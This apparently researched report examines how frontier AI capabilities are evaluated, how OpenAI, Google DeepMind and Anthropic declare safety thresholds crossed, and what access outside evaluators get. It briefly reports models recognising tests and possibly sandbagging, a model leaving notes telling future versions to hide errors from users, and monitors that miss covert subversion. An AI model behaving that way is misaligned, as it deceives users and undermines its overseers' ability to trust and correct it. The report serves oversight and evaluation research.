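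Adding harder tasks helps, but it can also change earlier results. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). When it rescored earlier, unchanged models, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributed these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation.

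The new tasks don't stay hard for long either. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier chart suggested, a set of tasks with room for two doublings lasts eight months. The problem isn't specific to METR. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the paper could only place Astra's time horizon between eight minutes and an hour.

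On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tests, which added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Models continued to improve exponentially on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

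An evaluator who tests only programming and one who also tests judgement could therefore give very different accounts of how close AI is to doing research on its own. The judgement tasks are probably closer to what a senior researcher does, but they are harder for an outsider to check. An automated test of whether a program works should give the same result on any computer, while two researchers may disagree about whether an evaluation is useful. The zero is also hard to interpret without knowing how many evaluations designed by people the same staff would have accepted.

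Results from real work vary even more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that the 80% time horizon on real tasks was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. His comparison is rough, because the companies and METR use different tasks and estimate their length differently.

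### From a test to a danger

Two evaluators who agree on a model's score can still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of how much language models help people in a biology laboratory. The researchers registered their plans in advance and had independent adjudicators assess the results.

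The 153 participants were novices. Of the 77 who could use language models, four (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five (6.6%) of the 76 who had only the internet. One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal.

With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, and a standard formula gives its 95% confidence interval:

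exp(ln 0.79 ± 1.96 × √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76)) = 0.22 to 2.8

The result is consistent with language models doing anything from cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. In a secondary analysis, the researchers combined the results of the individual laboratory tasks, which gave them more successes to analyze. They estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

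Suppose a developer's threshold is "significant uplift" to novices. One evaluator could say the model had not crossed it, since the group with AI did no better on the main measure. Another could cite the estimate of 1.4 and say that 40% more success at making a weapon would be significant by any sensible standard. The trial can't settle this, partly because the threshold has no number in it. "Significant" also has two meanings here. In statistics, it means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, while in a safety policy it means that the effect is big enough to matter. An effect can easily be big enough to matter and still fail the statistical test in a small trial.

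A numerical threshold would help, but this trial was too small for some obvious choices. If the threshold were a doubling of novices' success, the evaluators still could not rule it out, because both intervals include 2. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about the stronger models that developers have released since. It also tested a sequence of laboratory tasks rather than a complete weapons project. But it weakens the argument that a model must be dangerous because it beats experts on written questions about laboratory work. Novices may not know what to ask, or may get good advice and still carry out the experiment badly.

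### Why failure is weak evidence

Weak elicitation can make a capable model fail. An evaluator might give the model a confusing prompt, withhold a tool it needs or stop it before it has finished. METR tries to avoid this by choosing and adjusting the harness on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough computing budget. But another team might spend an extra month on the harness and get a success where METR recorded a failure.

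*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. In November 2026 it reported that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something looked fake or the task was an obvious trap. A model that recognises a test might behave well only for that test, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model is doing either, but it makes good behaviour or a low score less reassuring.

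METR saw Sol reason about its test environment too. The model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A second evaluator could reasonably read the same drop as an improvement.

Both problems make it harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. An evaluator who wants to show that a model can break into a certain kind of computer needs a genuine success and a record that lets others check for cheating. Showing that it can't means arguing that no reasonable prompt, tool or budget would have led to a success, and that the model was trying to succeed.

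Repeating a test doesn't always reveal what a model can do. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts will fail six runs in a row about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). More runs would fix that problem, but if the harness lacks a necessary tool, even a thousand failures wouldn't show how the model would perform with it.

### What a second evaluator needs to know

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, checked its set-up for SWE-bench Pro by first reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's coding software. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents the hardware, because a slow or overloaded computer can make a model fail.

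Someone who wanted to check METR's figure of 11.3 hours for Sol would need similar details:

- the exact version of the model, since OpenAI gave METR both the final version and one without the usual guardrails
- the version of the task set, the tasks themselves and any corrections to them
- the full instructions, harness and tools, including whether the model could search the internet
- the number of attempts, the limits on time and computing, and what METR did about runs that crashed
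- the rule for cheating, with the records of the attempts it affected
- the success rate, the formula for the curve and the uncertainty in the result
- the human times, who the testers were and how METR treated those who failed

METR publishes its analysis code and the data behind its main chart, so outsiders can recalculate those results with a different success rate or curve. But some of its tasks are private, and outsiders cannot run a new model on those unless METR gives them access.

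## Who declares that a model has crossed a developer's own safety threshold?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves whether one of their models has crossed a threshold, though they may ask outsiders for tests or opinions.

### OpenAI's advisory group and chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed of the three procedures. It covers three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and research that improves AI itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" for a model that would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm and "Critical" for one that would create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

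Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has reached one of those levels, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by an outside evaluator. It considers all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine its finding.

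The group's recommendations then go to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. That person makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But neither has to approve each decision, so a reversal depends on a director noticing a problem and pursuing it.

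At least it is clear who is responsible. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so they might find out if the chief executive had overruled it. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a model, with redactions where necessary, but not the group's recommendation.

A proposal to change a threshold also goes from the advisory group to the chief executive. The chief executive therefore decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and also makes the final decision, below the board, on where that threshold is set. The framework dates from April 2025. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

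### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company also sets lower *alert thresholds* to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose the company thought a model would become dangerous when it could solve 90% of a set of hacking tasks, and that models might gain 30 percentage points between assessments. It could then set the alert threshold at 60%.

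In 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as quoted in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). Google did not find that the model had reached the critical level, but it thought a revised version might do so within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

After an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level, consulting outside experts "as needed". If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if a test proves easier than its designers intended, because otherwise every later model would trigger the same alert. But a company in a hurry to launch might also move the threshold, and outsiders could have trouble telling the two cases apart.

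Google DeepMind also decides when to test again. It fully assesses a new frontier model before the first external release. It does another full assessment of later versions only if it judges that they have improved enough to undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

It is harder to tell who makes these decisions at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's framework leaves it to "the appropriate governance function" to decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, without naming a person or committee, and sends revisions to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the one-paragraph governance section thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment.

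### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic commits to fewer specifics about testing. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It relies instead on written arguments, which it publishes in risk reports every three to six months.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the company supervises itself. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. Once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time without judging whether the report was right.

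Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, must approve a risk report only when Anthropic goes ahead partly because it thinks its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create. Anthropic gave the trust more powers in April 2026, according to its public change log (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can now request an external review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These powers over reports and reviewers could bring a bad finding to light, but they don't include control over the finding itself.

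### OpenAI's designations

In little more than a year, OpenAI went from its first High designation in biology to its first Critical designation in cybersecurity.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's position | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High in biology | Stronger security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High in cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against the model itself misbehaving in large-scale internal use |
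| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Work on safeguards before a formal finding |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard |

The two High designations were precautionary. OpenAI did not need to prove that ChatGPT agent, which could operate a computer for its user, would help a novice make a weapon. A High designation requires safeguards against misuse, which can include training a model to refuse, monitoring requests and banning users. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the biology threshold, so by July it had already begun this work.

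The Critical label places a much heavier burden on OpenAI. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. To rule out Critical, OpenAI has to show that a model can do neither. It also has to decide how many systems count as "many" and what makes an attack new.

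On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated testing environments and limited network access. It also set up monitors to read the model's reasoning whenever Astra acted as an agent, including during training, and alert its security team to anything dangerous. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on further tests.

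This was a partial pause. Under the framework, once a model has reached Critical, OpenAI must completely halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But the advisory group's list of possible findings does not include "cannot rule out". That case falls under a general promise to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. OpenAI could therefore restrict development for 25 days on the grounds that "we cannot rule it out", when a finding that "it has crossed" would have required it to stop.

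The framework's April 2025 text has a long appendix on safeguards for High models but no equivalent for Critical ones, because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. So before it could continue developing a Critical model, OpenAI had to write the standard for doing so and then judge whether it had met that standard. It released Astra in September. The framework's strictest requirement, the halt, ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its own work, though this doesn't mean that the safeguards were inadequate.

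### Over one biological threshold but not the next

In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher CB-2 threshold.

As in Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates from leading universities. A model reaches CB-2 if, at every stage from designing the agent to spreading it, it can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

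The evidence for the CB-1 finding is easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, because its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It added that these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. The large laboratory trial with novices, which Anthropic had supported, produced results too imprecise to settle the matter. An outsider who reads that trial and the policy can see why a cautious company would apply the safeguards, but can't conclude that Opus 5.5 would help a novice build a weapon, because the trial used models from mid-2025.

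She can't easily test this herself either. The safeguards for CB-1 include classifiers, programs that block dangerous questions and answers, so they should block her tests on the public version of the model. Anthropic exempts some trusted users, and a biologist with an exemption could learn more.

An outsider has less evidence for judging the finding that Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2. She can read the threshold and the summary of tests that Anthropic publishes. The detailed questions and answers would be the best evidence, but publishing them could help someone make a weapon. To reach the threshold, the model must be able to replace the specialist at every stage, so Anthropic can rule this out by finding only one stage where it reliably can't. A model could be excellent at designing a pathogen and remain below CB-2 because it was poor at working out how to spread it. A convincing public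 summary would therefore identify the weak stage, or at least report how many experts had looked for a way around it.

Both baselines are hard to observe too. Anthropic compares the team using the new model with the same team using the best AI of 2023. No one will fund an experiment in which two teams try to create a pandemic pathogen, so the comparison has to rest on expert judgment.

Reaching CB-2 changes less than its description might suggest. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. Its recommendation for the whole industry is stricter and would probably mean protecting models from theft by states, but Anthropic has not committed to following that recommendation unilaterally.

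### Interpreting the rules

One objection to all of these procedures is that the company bound by a threshold also decides what the threshold means. That decision can have large consequences, as in the case of the framework's requirements for High cybersecurity models.

For these models, OpenAI lists safeguards against *misalignment* (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use, with no further condition. But in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, OpenAI describes models that could get around its security controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A reader could take this to require the safeguards for every High model, or only for High models that also have long-range autonomy.

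The broader reading fits the list better, though the explanation beside the list gives the narrower one some support. The choice would have mattered for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that a software company's own staff might use heavily. The narrower reading also makes the requirement depend on long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI has set no threshold because it classes that ability as a subject for further research. Badly drafted clauses are not unusual in contracts either, but OpenAI gets to choose how to interpret its own requirement, while neither company in a contract dispute can do so.

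A company can also keep its threshold but relax the safeguards required once a model crosses it. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may also consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Withholding an ability that anyone can get elsewhere does little good. But if several companies reason this way, the least careful one can lead the rest to weaken their safeguards, which is why OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective matters.

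### Rewriting the rules

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a category for persuasion. OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 revision, writing that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. It planned to handle the problem through its usage policies instead, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's explanation unconvincing and pointed out that the old Critical threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief.

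OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion is weaker than it looks, because the company introduced its five criteria for tracking a risk in the same revision that dropped it for not meeting them. Persuasion may still be a poor fit for a framework about sudden catastrophes, but Google DeepMind, with much the same public evidence, has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026. It had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund took this to mean the company would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. The new version dropped that language. It moved the most demanding security measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy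 without explaining why. It also replaced two thresholds for AI research with a single, higher one, two weeks after Anthropic said the lower of the two was becoming hard to rule out.

The old commitment was never as firm as many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company could not immediately provide the safeguards a model required, it would reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. In April 2026, Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company is with or without a policy.

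Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. If it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace of development and it would lose its influence on safety. One company might be unable to achieve some of the security Anthropic had promised for later models. Its thresholds had also turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, so no one could say whether a model approaching a threshold had crossed it.

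Williams and Freund report another reason, which is close to an admission that the objection is right. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky, who had defended provisional thresholds in 2024, led the rewrite. Anthropic hoped that reducing the consequences of a declaration would make it easier to be honest. That may have worked. In November it declared that its AI research threshold had been met, as Zinner reported. But a declaration is less useful to the public if it leads to little action.

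Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit that it would not pause than to leave in place a promise it would probably break, and they welcomed the new risk reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. They still worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". In October, for example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded that the company had met one of its safety goals early. The goal was to build an automated system that found ways around its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as everyone in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic set the goal, made the comparison and announced the result, although the bounty participants were outsiders.

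Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set and oversee the thresholds, on the grounds that food and drug companies are not the sole judges of their own products' safety. This would deal with the conflict of interest but would not make the biology tests any clearer. An outside panel in Anthropic's position in February would also have struggled to say whether the models had crossed the threshold. But a panel could decide how to handle such unclear results before a particular launch depends on the answer. State laws that make frameworks enforceable help only in part, since a company can still revise its framework.

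Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering another change. It publishes comparisons of the old and new texts that mark most of the revisions. On 26 May, Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Four months later, it found that Opus 5.5 had not reached the reworded threshold. The new wording may well be better, but readers would have more reason to trust the finding if Anthropic had also said whether Opus 5.5 was below the old threshold.

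## What can outside evaluators check, and what access do they need?

A developer that judges its own model can still let outsiders examine the evidence, but what they can establish depends on what the developer shows them. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model may discover that it can solve a hacking exercise, but she won't learn whether its training rewarded it for hiding mistakes, because the records that would show this are on the developer's computers.

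### Confirming, retesting and helping out

The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions of outside assessment. In *confirmation*, an assessor checks how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In *robustness* assessment, she tests the same safety claim with her own methods and may try to get around the model's safeguards. In *supplementation*, she provides expertise or staff the developer lacks, for example by designing a specialised test.

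Suppose a developer claims that its model can't enable a novice to complete a difficult laboratory step. An assessor doing confirmation might check whether the developer's written questions cover that step. One doing robustness work would write her own questions instead. A microbiologist hired by the developer to write its questions would be supplementing. Her work may greatly improve the test, but it doesn't verify the result, because the developer still runs the test and interprets it. A launch announcement that mentions "outside experts" could refer to any of these people.

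The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a threshold, while a model close to one might benefit from new methods in addition. Repeating a test only once can also mislead when the model is close to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 tasks out of 100 and the developer reports 48. If the model has an independent 48% chance of passing each task, a second run will reach 50 or more about 38% of the time. An assessor could contradict the developer by chance, so she would need to run the test several times.

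The Forum's report leaves developers to choose when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes. It also acknowledges that few organisations can do this work well, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

### Access to the model alone

The most basic access lets evaluators send a model prompts and read its answers. This is often enough to show what a model *can* do.

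What an evaluator can measure depends on which version of the model it gets. OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. The version without safeguards was better for measuring the model's ability, and the final version was better for finding out what a customer could get from it. A low score on the final version might reflect good safeguards on a dangerous model, and that danger would matter if someone later stole the model or found a way around the safeguards.

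Prompts are much less useful for showing that a model never does something. If an evaluator makes *n* independent attempts and sees no misbehaviour, the highest rate of misbehaviour *p* that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n

If a model doesn't misbehave in 1,000 test attempts, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a model that takes a million actions a day would misbehave about 3,000 times daily. Even this calculation assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model doesn't behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

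### Governments run their own tests

In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation, which tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks at a non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but beat them in some cases when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

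This was mostly robustness work in the Forum's sense. The institutes ran the tests themselves and compared the model with three others, including two from OpenAI, so readers didn't have to rely on Anthropic's scores. Without the bioinformatics tools, the institutes would have missed the cases where the model beat human experts.

Both bodies have since changed their names, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. They test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. In 2025 CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT agent, with early access to help it understand the system's design. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new security flaws and at first thought that an attacker could not use them, but further analysis showed otherwise. If the team had run out of time before that analysis, it would have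 given an honest but much more reassuring report.

Government testers can also have knowledge that a company lacks. The Forum notes that outside help is particularly useful in classified areas, where a developer may lack both the data and the expertise to write a good test. But the public can't inspect a classified test any more easily than a company's private one.

### Reasoning, documents and interviews

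A model's answer rarely shows how the model reached it. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw *chain of thought*, the working notes it writes before answering. These notes can help an evaluator spot sandbagging, provided they reflect what the model is doing.

OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about key claims. Evaluators always rely on assumptions about things they can't see, and written answers turn those assumptions into statements the company can later be held to. But the answers are unverified until someone tests them.

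An evaluator's access determines how she can check a developer's statement that it didn't train its model on her private tasks. With access only to the model, she could compare its scores on those tasks and on new ones, much as ARC Prize does with public and hidden tasks. With documents and interviews, she could ask the engineers who assembled the training data how they kept the tasks out. With the training data, she could search for the tasks. Each method catches errors that the previous one would miss, though even a search can miss a reworded task.

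For its 2025 review of an Anthropic pilot risk report, METR received three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are probably the hardest for a company to tailor to an evaluator, since the people who wrote them may not have expected one to read them. Written answers give the company time to choose its words. Interviews let the evaluator ask follow-up questions, and employees may mention things that nobody thought to write down.

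The company still selects much of this material. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, but gave only summaries of the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had seen some of the underlying evidence through other work with Anthropic, but had not reviewed whether the company was right to leave it out. A reviewer who has only a summary of the survey can check whether the conclusion follows from it, but needs the questions and individual answers to check whether the summary is fair.

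This kind of evidence can support the claim that a company has good reasons for its conclusion, if the material the company supplied is honest and complete. It would not reliably expose a company trying to deceive the reviewer.

### Training records and internal logs

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the claims, which illustrate why some questions need deeper access.

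| OpenAI's claim | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Records of what training rewarded, and the model's reasoning at the time |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The model, earlier versions of it and enough computing power to run new tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of that use, including activity that no monitor flagged |
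| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The monitoring system, tried on examples where the right answer is known |

An outsider with ordinary access could make some progress on the claim about tests, but hardly any on the other three. The problem has already arisen with training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes an OpenAI finding that Sol, during its training, began leaving notes that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Someone testing only the finished model might never have seen these notes.

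Apollo will get training results with the available reasoning and rewards, and will be able to query *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved partway through training. If bad behaviour appears between two checkpoints, Apollo can check what the model was rewarded for in that period.

The claim about internal use is the hardest to support because it is a claim that something never happened. The access OpenAI listed for Apollo's first stage includes records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors had flagged. Those records could disprove the claim but can't prove it, because they would not include attempts the monitors missed. Apollo would also need a random sample of unflagged activity, and the 3/n calculation applies there too. If Apollo read 10,000 sessions out of a million and found no attempts, there could still be about 300 in the full million.

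### What an audit can promise

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of practice in January 2026. An auditor at the lower levels relies heavily on the company's information and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. She might support the claim that a model scored below a threshold on certain tests, but not that the company's models as a whole are under control. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 to be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. These include risks from models that only its staff use, since those models can cause harm without being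 released.

They regard AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the audited company only at AAL-4, so no evaluator can honestly promise that at present, even one working in the developer's office.

A good audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one changes. For example, if an auditor approved a monitoring system that covered ten internal tools, her approval should not extend to an eleventh added the following week.

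### Two researchers at OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. METR and Redwood Research tried a limited version of this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal system for monitoring AI agents.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

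OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every flaw they found that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word that those flaws are gone. To confirm the fixes, someone would have to test the system again. That system would differ somewhat from the one METR and Redwood assessed, because they evaluated it as it stood on 21 July or earlier and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

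### METR's team inside Anthropic

Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and roughly the access of its own risk assessment teams. They are the only evaluators so far in the highest of its three tiers, which Reuters describes:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
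- The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- The highest tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. An evaluator can't request a document she doesn't know exists, but an employee may tell her about it.

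The evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Withholding the first two is easy to justify, but withholding the architecture is harder to defend because the way a company builds a model can affect its safety. For instance, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, reading its chain of thought would be less informative. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. That worry is fair, since METR signed an agreement with OpenAI a month later. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic tries to share architectural details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the team's work hidden from its other researchers, including those on other Anthropic projects.

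Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, and one obvious difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

This looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe them. The team can look beyond a single model to the company's practices, and it depends less on documents Anthropic selects.

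### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations have quite different jobs.

Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the review will examine how well those tests measure the behaviour they target. This is confirmation, and its result could affect many of OpenAI's claims, because a poor test can make every model look well behaved.

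METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This is robustness work because METR will set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments. It can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, but only in the run OpenAI has opened to it. If METR finds no misbehaviour, that result would not apply to a different model. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

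Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says their work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to extra help with OpenAI's own work than to an outside check.

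Apollo will send six people for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 17 times as much labour as METR and Redwood put into their three-week pilot. Apollo will publish one report on what training encourages and another on tests, internal use and whether monitors would detect subversion. Its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

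### Who decides what the public reads

Access lets an evaluator reach a conclusion, but everyone else learns only what the evaluator is allowed to publish. The terms for publishing have varied widely over a few months in 2026.

| Arrangement | The developer's power over publication | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI must approve the post | That OpenAI required approval |
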